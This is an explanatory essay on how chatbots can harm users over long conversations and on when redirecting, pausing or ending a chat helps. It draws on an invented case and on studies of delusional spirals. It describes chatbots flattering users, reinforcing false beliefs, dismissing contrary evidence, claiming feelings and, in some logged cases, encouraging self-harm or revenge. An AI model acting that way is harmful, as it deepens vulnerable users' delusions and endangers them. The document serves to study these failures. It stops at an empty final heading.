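# When and how an AI should redirect, pause or end a conversation it is harming

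## What do redirecting, pausing and ending mean, and how do they differ from refusing?

Developers usually train chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as a request for help making a weapon. But some harm builds up over a long conversation in which each reply looks acceptable on its own. Refusing requests does little about this kind of harm. The chatbot can instead steer the conversation elsewhere (redirecting), or the conversation can stop for a while (pausing) or close for good (ending).

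An invented conversation shows how redirecting, pausing, ending and refusing differ. Joan asks a chatbot how to plot tide heights in a spreadsheet, and it explains. In her second message, she says that some small earthquakes fell close to the highest tides and asks whether anyone has studied this. The chatbot answers, correctly, that seismologists have. She then makes up a rule based on prime numbers, and the chatbot turns it into a formula and calls the idea creative. By her fourth message, the rule has matched seven out of nine earthquakes. The chatbot calls this striking without asking how many other rules she tried first.

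In her fifth message, sent at three in the morning, Joan says she has not slept since Friday and has never thought so clearly. The chatbot replies that good ideas often come at odd hours. She asks why no expert has seen the pattern, and it answers that outsiders sometimes notice what specialists miss. In the seventh turn it writes a summary of her theory. In the eighth she says her husband wants her to come to bed and is probably afraid of what she has found. The chatbot sympathises with her for being ahead of the people around her. The ninth turn contains a prediction that a major earthquake will strike on Thursday. In the tenth Joan writes that she will resign in the morning and drive to the coast to warn people, and she asks for help with the resignation letter.

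Suppose the chatbot now refuses. A refusal declines one request and leaves the conversation open, so the chatbot would tell Joan that it cannot help with the letter. She can then write the letter herself in two minutes, or ask for a leaflet about Thursday, and the chatbot will not have taken back anything it told her about the theory.

Redirecting means steering the conversation away from a harmful course while continuing to talk. The chatbot might explain that seven matches out of nine mean little if she tried rules until one fitted, and admit that it was wrong to call the result striking. It might add that two nights without sleep can make anyone feel certain, suggest that she sleep before sending anything, and ask whether her husband is still awake. It could also offer to help with the letter later in the week, which would redirect her while refusing almost nothing.

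A pause is an interruption after which the conversation may resume. The mildest kind is a notice that Joan has been chatting for hours, with a button to continue. A firmer kind locks the text box until noon. In both cases, the earlier conversation, including the praise, is still there when she comes back.

Ending a conversation means closing it so that nobody can send another message in it. Joan would see a last reply and no text box. Ending a conversation doesn't have to close the user's account. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) describes a version in which the user can start a new chat immediately.

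### Why refusal does not cover the case

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) discusses a user much like Joan, who has gone two nights without sleep, feels invincible and enthusiastically tells ChatGPT that they can drive around the clock. The company conceded that its chatbot might miss the danger and subtly reinforce the idea by exploring it with curiosity. It planned for ChatGPT to explain instead that sleep deprivation is dangerous and recommend rest before any action. That reply is a redirection and could hardly be a refusal, since the user has not asked for anything.

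A filter that sorts requests into permitted and forbidden would pass everything Joan has asked for, because people need spreadsheet formulas, summaries and resignation letters every day. A stricter filter would inconvenience those people and still miss the harm to Joan, which came from the sequence, as each reply made the next step look more reasonable. Researchers call an exchange like this a delusional spiral, in which a user and a chatbot strengthen each other's false beliefs over a long stretch. Stanford (2026) describes the chatbot as giving endless attention and reassurance without the pushback that a friend or therapist would usually give.

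Even when there is a request to refuse, refusing it may not change the course of the conversation. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of emotionally and ethically sensitive conversations, found that refusals repeated word for word did not remove the risk. Users escalated or gave up while the chatbot kept giving the same response. The study borrows the term "interactional dead end" for this situation. It suggests adding something to the refusal, such as an acknowledgement of the user's view or a next step they could take.

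Researchers do not agree on where refusal stops and redirection begins. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) counts it as an implicit refusal when a model deliberately steers the dialogue away from what the user seems to want. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how far chatbots reinforce one-sided emotional bonds, uses a narrower definition. It instructs the language model that plays its simulated user that caution, suggestions of professional help and attempts to redirect "are not refusals". Only a clear and repeated rejection of what the user is pressing for counts. Refusal rates from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable. The narrower definition is more helpful for Joan's case, because the broad one groups a chatbot that talks her into going to bed with one that only declines to write her letter.

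Some experimental evidence supports the distinction between refusing and leaving. Ensign and colleagues had three openly available models continue real chat transcripts and gave them a way to leave the conversation, which researchers call bailing. Depending on the model and the kind of exit, the models bailed without a matching refusal in 0 to 13% of conversations. Part of that range is an estimate, because a model that bails often writes nothing else that could be checked for a refusal. The models were also small, even for 2025. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training, tended to make two of the models they tested refuse less often and bail more often. If bailing were just a stronger form of refusing, both rates should have fallen.

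### How a chat works

A model needs someone to give it a way to leave a conversation because of how Joan's app and the model exchange messages. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, defines a conversation as a list of messages, each labeled with its source. The model is only one participant, the assistant. When Joan sends her tenth message, the model also receives her earlier nine and its own replies. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full history with every request, because by default the service keeps nothing between requests.

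These earlier messages, together with any instructions from the company or the app's developer, make up the context, which the model reads before it writes each reply. Once the chatbot has written "creative" and "striking", those words are part of Joan's context, and the model reads them again at every later turn. When a conversation grows too long for the model to read in full, ChatGPT cuts the history, favouring the newest and most relevant parts. OpenAI notes that the user may not know which parts the model still sees. In a conversation much longer than Joan's, ChatGPT could cut the remark about not sleeping since Friday but keep the theory.

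The model then has to answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the raw text that a chat model works from. The messages appear in order, separated by special markers, and a final marker opens the assistant's turn. The model continues from there, one fragment at a time, until it produces a marker that closes its message. Control then returns to the app, which waits for the user.

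The model cannot leave the conversation from within this loop. OpenAI's format includes a field called "end_turn", but it only hands control back to the application. A model that wrote "Good night, Joan" and stopped would have to reply again as soon as she sent another message. Joan can stop the exchange by closing the app, and the software can stop it by no longer passing on her messages. The model can stop it only if the software provides a way to do so. Ensign and colleagues tried three: a tool the model can call, a fixed phrase the software detects, and a separate question, inserted into the conversation, about whether the model wants to continue.

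What a chatbot writes depends a good deal on preference training. This takes a model that can already continue text and follow instructions, and adjusts it towards replies that people, or a model trained to predict people's ratings, score highly. In the standard recipe that Lambert sets out, people compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any reply a score *r*. They assume that people prefer reply A to reply B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)), so people are equally likely to prefer either of two replies with equal scores, and prefer a reply that scores one point higher about 73% of the time. The chatbot then writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what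 we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same loop with several signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For one update in April 2025, the company added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to these signals.

### Who may come to harm

Joan may lose her job, and she is about to drive to the coast after two nights awake. The people she means to warn may panic or leave home for nothing, and anyone on the road with her is in some danger too. Companies have tended to handle harm to others under a separate procedure. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that when it detected users planning to harm others, it sent their conversations to human reviewers, who could ban accounts and refer imminent threats of serious physical harm to the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy. Joan would probably fall into neither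 group, because she doesn't intend to harm anyone.

On some views, the model itself is a third party that a conversation may harm. Anthropic built its conversation-ending feature mainly because of this possibility, though it says it remains highly uncertain whether its models have any moral status. Ensign and colleagues point out that a model usually has to keep replying to a user who abuses it at length, even if it produces text asking to leave. They also grant that consent may make no sense for a language model.

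That third possibility mostly concerns conversations unlike Joan's, in which the user abuses the model or keeps asking it for harmful material. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (2026) isolates the abuse by having the user grow more hostile while the task stays harmless. Drawing on earlier research, it notes that people can judge refusing, redirecting, confronting the user and simply continuing the task differently, even as responses to the same insult. The same four moves are available in both kinds of conversation, but their consequences differ. Someone who has spent an hour insulting a chatbot usually loses little when the chat closes, whereas Joan would still be awake in the small hours, believing her theory, with one fewer source of conversation that might talk her out of it.

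### What the model decides and what the product imposes

The model makes some of these moves through its own output, while the surrounding product imposes others regardless of what the model writes. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes both further training of the model and changes to the product. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an October 2025 update trained GPT-5 Instant to detect distress more accurately and to de-escalate, which means lowering a person's agitation by the way it talks with them. The break reminders that ChatGPT shows during long sessions come from the product.

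Switching to another model is also a product measure, but it fits none of the four terms: the conversation continues, and a different model answers. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that conversations with signs of acute distress would go to a slower reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. A month later, OpenAI was sending some of them to the newly trained GPT-5 Instant instead. It has since retired both models from ChatGPT. In a statement reproduced on Simon Willison's blog, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch applied message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.

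Anthropic switches models to counter misuse. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes classifiers, which automatically check every request for misuse such as offensive hacking. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model usually answers, with a visible notice, and keeps answering until the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead, and the user can edit the message or send it to the less capable model.

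Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes refusals the model writes, which arrive as ordinary text, from those in which a classifier cuts the reply off. After a cut-off, the developer has to remove or rephrase the offending turn, or clear the history, or else the refusals continue. Refusing one message can therefore block the whole conversation until somebody edits the context.

Some measures depend on both the product and the model. Anthropic's conversation-ending feature is built into the product, but the model chooses whether to use it. Pauses can work this way too. Ensign and colleagues mention Auren, a personal-growth app built on Claude, in which the model can block a user for a length of time it chooses.

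A timer would go off after the same number of hours if Joan had spent the night on her tax return, because it takes no account of what anyone has written. It also can't be persuaded. The model can consider the missed sleep, the husband and the drive to the coast, and fit its reply to them, but it is working from a context in which it has agreed with her since the third turn. A separate classifier can read the conversation without having to continue it, but it can catch only what its makers built it to look for. A check for offensive hacking would not flag Joan's conversation.

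## How can a conversation do harm when each reply looks acceptable?

The chatbot's early replies to Joan are hard to fault one at a time, but together with her messages they form a feedback loop.

Joan begins with a belief she holds loosely. The chatbot finds something to say in its favour, which is rarely difficult. Joan treats the answer as a second opinion, although the chatbot based it on her own words. She then states the belief more firmly, and the chatbot responds to this firmer claim with its earlier agreement already in the conversation. After a few rounds, she interprets everything through the belief. She takes a match with the prime-number rule as support. Because she and the chatbot have agreed that other people miss what she sees, she also takes support from the reactions of people who could correct her, such as the experts' silence and her husband's worry.

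Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, compare this feedback loop to *folie à deux*, a psychiatric term for a false belief that grows as two people reinforce it. They also describe a rival explanation, in which the user would have become deluded anyway and the chatbot only supplied material for the delusion. Radio and television have long shaped what people's delusions were about without necessarily causing them. If chatbots are like that, changing how they reply would do little to help users like Joan.

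### Chat logs from people who spiralled

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the conversations of 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Some answered a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit support group for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally. The team excluded non-English logs, files it could not parse, and logs that showed no sign of delusion. That left 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067.

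About half of the participants developed pseudoscientific theories, and about half discussed whether the AI was sentient. One came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future, an idea that began with the chatbot's mistaken explanation of some physics. The chatbot flattered them for deciding to notify space agencies. Another participant showed the chatbot articles and accounts from people they knew that contradicted the story they had built up with it, and the chatbot dismissed the evidence. One participant died by suicide while messaging with the chatbot.

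There were too many messages to label by hand, so the researchers defined 28 kinds of message and had one of Google's Gemini models score how well each message fit each kind, from 0 to 10, with the three preceding messages for context. A high enough score counted as a match. To check the model, the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves. It agreed with the human majority 78% of the time but tended to mark too many messages as matches. The humans confirmed 183 of the 299 matches it had marked in this sample.

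This weakness affects some findings more than others. Praise or encouragement appeared in about 65% of the average participant's chatbot messages, and the human reviewers confirmed 15 of 18 examples. In about 21% of messages the chatbot claimed or implied that it was conscious or had feelings, and the reviewers confirmed 13 of 14 examples. In 37.5% of messages the chatbot gave the user or their ideas some grand, historic or cosmic importance, but the reviewers confirmed only 4 of 13 examples, so the true share may be far lower.

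The study counts both praise and restatement as signs of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's good. Moore and colleagues put the share of sycophantic chatbot messages above 80% in one part of the paper and above 70% in another, and use the lower figure in their online summary. Many of these messages would seem merely polite. When one user wondered whether an AI's inability to feel stillness might prevent it from being sentient, the chatbot offered to explore this "huge potential angle" in AI research and philosophy. A kind teacher might say something similar, but probably wouldn't say it several hundred times to the same student.

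The study also looked at which messages went with longer conversations. For each kind of message, the researchers fitted the equation

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the message is of this kind, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation already over)

so that e^β₁ estimates how many times longer the conversation goes on after such a message than after other messages at the same relative point. After a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long. After a message in which the chatbot claimed to be sentient, it was more than 50% longer. These are correlations, and long conversations may simply give people more time to become attached. The equation also has no term for differences between participants. Two people supplied almost half of all the messages, and a few users who had conversations that were both romantic and very long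 could produce much of the effect.

Some replies were clearly unacceptable. The researchers confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings after 66% of these, and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56%. After about 10%, it encouraged or assisted self-harm. Of the 82 messages about violence towards others, the chatbot discouraged violence after about 17%. The paper gives the rate at which it encouraged violence as 33% in its charts and 17% in its text. Both figures are weak evidence, because human reviewers checked 10 replies that Gemini had marked as encouraging violence and confirmed only 3, and only two participants wrote more than four violent messages. Individual cases are still disturbing. One user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend.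 The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first, and take revenge afterwards if he still wanted to.

All 19 logs are from people who came forward because something had gone wrong, so the logs cannot show how common delusional spirals are. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites almost 300 cases that the Human Line Project had documented. Nobody knows how many people spiralled without telling anyone, or how many had equally long and flattering conversations and came to no harm.

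The logs cannot establish cause either. Moore and colleagues had no official diagnoses and no comparison group. They excluded logs without delusions, so they cannot say whether these users got more praise than other GPT-4o users in the same months. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people about their experience of such an episode, but these participants had also identified themselves as having had one.

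### Why a rational user can spiral

In a simulation, the same user can talk to chatbots that differ in only one respect, a comparison missing from the logs. Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who is unsure of a single yes-or-no fact, *H*. In Joan's case, *H* = 1 could mean that her rule does not predict earthquakes, which is the truth, and *H* = 0 could mean that it does. She starts out thinking both are equally likely. Each round of the conversation has four steps.

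1. The user voices an opinion, with a probability that matches her belief. If she is 60% sure that the rule works, she says so 60% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts that bear on the question. When *H* = 1, each fact points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and towards the false belief with probability 2/5. If *H* were 0, these probabilities would be the other way round.
3. The chatbot chooses what to report. With probability 1 − π it is impartial, and reports one of the two facts at random. With probability π it is sycophantic, and reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, inventing it if necessary.
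4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. She assumes that the chatbot is impartial.

The number π therefore measures how sycophantic the chatbot is, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). The chatbot only backs whatever she said last and has no aim of convincing her of anything.

With these numbers, a reply that favours the false belief multiplies the belief's odds by (3/5) ÷ (2/5), or 1.5. One takes Joan from 50% to 60%, which makes her more likely to voice the false belief in the next round and have it confirmed again. Three in a row take her to 77%. Once she has heard 12 more replies for the belief than against it, she is over 99% sure, which Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic delusional spiral.

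The simulations covered 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, π, the share of replies that were sycophantic. With an impartial chatbot, users almost never spiralled. They spiralled significantly more often at π = 0.1, and the rate kept rising until it reached one half at π = 1. The other half of users at that level became sure of the truth, but only because they happened to voice it first, since the chatbot's replies no longer depended on the facts.

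Part of this harm comes from the chatbot making up claims rather than from flattery. To separate the two, the researchers simulated a chatbot that made up random claims regardless of the user's opinion. It also misled some users, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did at every level of π above zero.

They then restricted the sycophantic chatbot to true statements. It could still choose which of its two facts to report, and that was enough to increase spiralling significantly, even at π = 0.1. An impartial chatbot reports a fact that favours the false belief 40% of the time. When a user has voiced that belief, a sycophantic chatbot can report such a fact unless both facts favour the truth, which happens with probability 3/5 × 3/5 = 36%. The user therefore hears accurate support for her mistake 64% of the time. If she had voiced the truth instead, she would have heard support for it 84%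 of the time, which helps to explain why the truthful chatbot misleads fewer people than the one that invents facts.

With the same settings, once the user is nearly certain of the false belief, the average reply pushes her further into it if more than roughly one reply in six is sycophantic. For a chatbot limited to true statements, the threshold is about 42%. Chandra and colleagues cite measured sycophancy rates of 50 to 70% for leading models in 2025, though they treat this as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Joan's chatbot began with a true but selective statement when it told her that seismologists had studied tides and earthquakes but left out how little that research supported her own theory.

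This user may seem irrational because she trusts a flatterer, so the researchers also modelled a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic. She estimates how sycophantic it is from its replies while also weighing what it tells her. Warned users spiralled far less, but when π was between 0.1 and 0.5 they still did so more often than with an impartial chatbot. At higher levels, they detected the flattery and stopped believing the chatbot. When the chatbot kept to true statements, warned users had more trouble detecting the flattery, and their risk of spiralling stayed above that baseline for every π from 0.2 upwards.

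Two cases suggest that warnings have limited effect on real people too. Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks came to believe he had made a mathematical discovery. Chat transcripts show that both men began to suspect their chatbots were flattering them but continued the conversations.

The simulation shows that flattery alone can produce a spiral, even when the user is neither ill nor careless. It provides little evidence of how often this happens, because the simulated user learns about the world only from the chatbot and never takes time to reconsider or asks a friend. Joan has a husband in the next room who can offer another view, but that helps only as long as she listens to him.

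### Experiments with people

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested a similar prediction on 557 people with a harmless puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them. Over three rounds, a chatbot answered each guess with another sequence, and participants rated how sure they were. The rule was that all the numbers were even, but most people first think of something narrower, such as "increases by two". A chatbot that answers this guess with 8, 10, 12 confirms it and teaches the person nothing. Joan could keep believing her rule about primes and tides in the same way, as long as nobody looked for earthquakes that contradicted it.

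When the sequences came from a fixed random list, 29.5% of participants found the rule. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1 behaving as it normally does, 5.9% found it, close to the 8.4% who did so with a chatbot instructed to confirm their guesses. The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as a deliberately sycophantic one. So a chatbot can make someone more confident in a wrong idea within minutes, even without instructions to flatter them.

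A larger experiment points the other way. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat. Of 249 researchers who made predictions about the result, 82% had expected the chatbot to drive people apart. A more sycophantic version brought people together less, but still did not push them further apart than having no chat.

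Conlon and Schwardmann think that people learned useful facts from the chatbot and discounted its flattery, much like the warned user in the simulation. Their result is good evidence against the idea that any flattering chat makes people more extreme, but it applies less to a case like Joan's. Each of their chats concerned one decision in a task the experimenters had explained, and the chatbot could draw on considerations on both sides. Joan's theory is her own, each of her messages builds on the last reply, and by the third hour the chatbot has stopped mentioning anything that counts against her theory.

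### What keeps a spiral going

Mehta and colleagues went back to the 19 participants' logs to study who was influencing whom. They used labels showing whether each message endorsed a delusion, meaning its writer seemed to believe something impossible or wildly implausible. By this measure, 28.6% of the chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion, compared with 15.3% of the users'. Some of that gap may be due to length, since a chatbot's reply is usually longer than the message it answers and so has more room for such a claim.

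Their statistical model lets earlier messages influence later ones along four routes: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, from the user to the user's own later messages, and from the chatbot to its own. Each route has a running total, *z*, which rises with every delusional message and then decays by a fixed proportion per turn. For the chatbot's next message, the model says

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α + β₁*z*₁ + β₂*z*₂

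where *p* is the probability that the message endorses a delusion, *z*₁ comes from the user's earlier messages and *z*₂ from the chatbot's own. The equation for the user's next message has the same form. The left-hand side is the log-odds, and adding 1 to it multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Each β measures how strongly a route pushes, and each half-life measures how quickly the push fades, in turns of whoever is being influenced.

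| Route of influence | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Average accumulated influence, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user affects the chatbot strongly but briefly, and about 1% of the effect remains after three turns. The chatbot's own delusional messages affect it less at first, but about 44% of that effect remains after three turns. By then the chatbot has often written more of them, and the effects add up. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which stores the energy of each push and keeps turning. For about a quarter of the chatbots' messages, the accumulated effect had multiplied the odds of another delusional reply by more than seven. In the model,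 a typical chatbot starts with a 7% chance of endorsing a delusion, and an increase of that size raises it to 36%.

The logs provide some evidence that the chatbot influences the user, rather than merely going along with a person who is becoming deluded anyway. The statistical model predicted users' messages significantly worse when it left out the chatbot's influence on the user. With this many messages, even a slight influence would be statistically significant, so the size of the effect is more informative. On average, the chatbot's influence raised the odds of a delusional message from the user by a factor of about 1.5.

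These findings show that one kind of message helps to predict another, but they don't prove that one causes the other. Something outside the conversation, such as a worsening illness, could cause both. The method may also overstate the chatbot's influence. A user who types "go on" is asking for more of the same without endorsing it, yet the method would attribute the next delusional reply largely to the chatbot's own earlier messages. The study did not look at what happens when a chatbot corrects the user, which would be the most useful thing to know in Joan's case. An experiment could answer these questions, but nobody can ethically try to induce delusions in people.

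The finding fits the way a chatbot works, since its own earlier replies are part of the context. Drift away from the character that a model's developers trained it to have may also contribute. Mehta and colleagues argue that public discussion has concentrated on sycophancy and overlooked consistency, which developers usually try to improve. If they are right, Joan's chatbot might continue with the theory even after a fairly neutral message from her, because it has already called the results striking and would have to contradict itself to change course. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether a model can recover after writing something harmful, and propose doing this by replaying real conversations, as *DelusionEval* (2026) does.

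### When safeguards weaken

Developers train models to respond safely when a user is in danger, but the effect of that training may weaken as a conversation gets longer. On 26 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It said ChatGPT might correctly name a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicidal intent but, many messages later, give an answer that went against its safeguards. The company said it was working to make the safeguards last through long conversations and carry over from one conversation to the next.

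On the same day, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI in California. Their son had died by suicide that April, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it, that it validated his suicidal thoughts, and that it discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026) describes the suit as bringing chatbot sycophancy before a jury.

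Even if OpenAI's count is right, it would not by itself refute the parents' account. A chatbot can recommend a hotline many times and still do harm with what it writes in between, as the company's own example implies. Other plaintiffs have since sued on various grounds. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs, all from one week in October 2026.

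*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tested newer models in simulated conversations of about 100 turns and also found that the share of safe replies kept falling. In the worst case, with one of Google's Gemma 4 models, only 15% of replies were safe. The conversations were designed to draw out unsafe replies, so they are closer to the case of a user who asks for harmful material than to Joan's. The results also do not show that accumulated context alone caused the decline.

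*Lost in Delusion* (2026) comes closer to her situation. It compares pairs of simulated conversations in which both users become equally distressed but only one is deluded. Runs of replies that accepted the user's premises were associated with slightly more safety interventions when the user was only distressed, but markedly fewer when the user was also deluded. A chatbot that agrees someone has had a terrible week can still suggest help, but one that agrees they have discovered how to predict earthquakes no longer has a reason to.

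But the models differed widely. In the deluded conversations, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 intervened 67% of the time at the first turn that showed mild signs of trouble, and its rate levelled off by the eighth turn. Two openly available models, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, hardly intervened.

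## Why does training make an assistant keep the conversation going?

Joan's chatbot answers all ten of her messages and never suggests that they stop for the night. The company that made it may not have intended this. Four features of how developers build and train chatbots make this behavior more likely: the chat format requires a reply to every message, example dialogues rarely show an assistant leaving, raters score one reply at a time, and some products reward continued use.

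The evidence is stronger for some of these causes than for others. Developers' documents describe the chat format and the scoring of single replies, and one company has published how it rewarded continued use. The claim about example dialogues is an inference from how developers describe their training. How much each cause contributes is also uncertain, because measuring that would require training the same model with and without each one, which outsiders cannot do with a commercial chatbot.

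### A reply to every message

The model has to answer every message Joan sends. The same is true in training, where only replies are rated, so no rating can make silence more likely.

The format explains why the chatbot cannot leave on its own, but not why its replies keep giving Joan reasons to write back. It also allows a reply like "Good night, Joan, and please sleep before you send anything."

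Example dialogues may explain part of that. Before the rating stage, developers train a model to imitate ideal responses, which OpenAI says come from people or existing models. A typical example would be a question followed by a good answer. Longer examples probably end because the writer had covered the task, not because the assistant decided that the conversation was doing harm. Training on many such examples therefore gives a model many ways to answer but hardly any ways to end a conversation.

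In its account, OpenAI does not say whether any of its examples show an assistant leaving. This explanation is also limited because models first learn from enormous amounts of ordinary text, which includes examples of people saying good night, hanging up and walking out, and because they leave some conversations when developers offer them an exit. A shortage of examples probably makes closing messages rare but not impossible.

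The rarity of closing messages matters because the rating stage can only strengthen the kinds of replies the model produces. Suppose the model writes a closing message once in a thousand replies, and training samples eight replies to each prompt. The chance that at least one of the eight is a closing message is 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8%. For more than 99% of prompts, every rated reply continues the conversation, so raters can't choose a closing message even if they would prefer one.

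### What a rater sees

Suppose the model does write a closing message. Joan has asked for a summary of her theory, and a rater compares two replies. The rater gives 0.6 to a clear, helpful summary and 0.4 to a reply saying that this is a good place to stop for tonight. These scores are reasonable, because only the summary gives Joan what she asked for, and nothing on the screen shows that three turns later she will want to resign.

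These invented scores differ by only 0.2. Under the formula that links reward scores to people's choices, that corresponds to preferring the summary 55% of the time, not far from a coin toss. Training can turn this slight preference into a strong habit. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. In the ideal case, training then multiplies the original probability of each reply by

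e^(*r*/β)

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here *r* is the reply's score and β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, the summary gains on the closing message by a factor of e^(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. Two replies that started out equally likely end up at 88% and 12%. If the closing message started at one in a thousand and all the other replies score 0.6, it falls to about one in 7,400.

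Although nobody in this example values long conversations, training favors continuing them if raters find a closing message even slightly less satisfying to read than an answer. Developers have documented the practice of rating single responses, but that raters mark closing messages down is an inference, and they might sometimes prefer a good closing message.

A written scoring standard can build in a similar preference. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes training models to cope with users who work towards harmful material over several turns, so it concerns misuse rather than a user like Joan. A model judge reads the dialogue and scores the latest reply from 0 to 3 for helpfulness and from −3 to 3 for harmlessness. These scores serve as the training reward.

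| Reply | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Scored separately, by quality of information | −3 to −1 |
| Plain refusal, such as "I can't answer" | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal with a meaningful alternative | 1 | 1 or more, depending on its reasoning |
| Full, well-reasoned reply that prevents harm | Up to 3 | Up to 3 |

A plain refusal is therefore safer than a harmful reply but scores lower than a reply that explains or guides. The judge's instructions also list meaningfully moving the conversation forward as part of helpfulness.

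Much of this is sensible. People who repeatedly meet the same bare refusal tend to escalate or give up, and a reply that offers them something else to do is usually better. Under the rubric, the judge should also treat a reply as harmless if it corrects dangerous advice from an earlier turn, which gives a model credit for changing course. But the rubric has no provision for ending a conversation. A brief message that did so would offer no guidance, so the judge would probably give it zero on both scales at any turn. An ending that gave reasons and told the user where else to turn might score well, but after fifty attempts to get harmful material, a brief ending may be enough.

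### When ending scores higher

Scoring the whole conversation can capture harm that a rater misses at the seventh turn but that has appeared by the tenth. Whether this solves the problem depends on what goes into the score.

Suppose the score is the sum of the ratings for all the replies. If the chatbot carries on for ten more replies rated 0.6 each, it scores 6.0. If it ends with a very good closing message rated 0.9, it scores only 0.9, because no replies follow. Carrying on now leads by 5.1, up from 0.2 with single replies, even though this closing message is better than the earlier one.

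If each further turn does 0.7 of harm, on the same scale as the ratings, subtracting that harm makes each reply worth 0.6 − 0.7, or −0.1. Ten replies total −1.0, so ending the conversation is now clearly better. But the result depends on the amount of harm. At 0.5 per turn, continuing totals 1.0 and is narrowly better than ending.

The chatbot could also redirect Joan. This might earn lower ratings than carrying on in the same way, but do much less harm.

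| What the chatbot does | Rating per reply | Harm per turn | Turns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on, harm not counted | 0.6 | not counted | 10 | 6.0 |
| Carries on, harm counted | 0.6 | 0.7 | 10 | −1.0 |
| Ends the conversation | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Redirects, and Joan argues for ten turns | 0.5 | 0.1 | 10 | 4.0 |
| Redirects, and Joan goes to bed after two turns | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.8 |

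The general condition has to compare ending with the best way of carrying on. Let *V* be the value of ending now, including any harm the ending itself does. Let *c* stand for a course the chatbot could follow instead, lasting *n* more turns, with rating *r*ₖ and harm *h*ₖ at turn *k*. The chatbot should end the conversation when

*V* > max over *c* of E[ Σₖ₌₁ⁿ (*r*ₖ − *h*ₖ) ]

where E means the average over the ways the conversation might go. If the only alternative is to continue with a constant rating *r* and constant harm *h*, this simplifies to *h* > *r* − *V*/*n*. With the numbers above, the threshold is 0.6 − 0.09, or 0.51 of harm per turn.

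*V* is not always positive. If the user is in danger and has nobody else to talk to, ending the conversation could be worse than almost anything else the chatbot might do.

The last row of the table shows a problem with adding up ratings. The best outcome is for Joan to go to bed after two replies, but the chatbot's score would then be a fifth of what it would be if she argued for ten turns, because the total includes a rating for each reply and nothing for her sleep. A score meant to reflect her interests would have to include what happens to her after the chat.

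### What OpenAI learned from users' ratings

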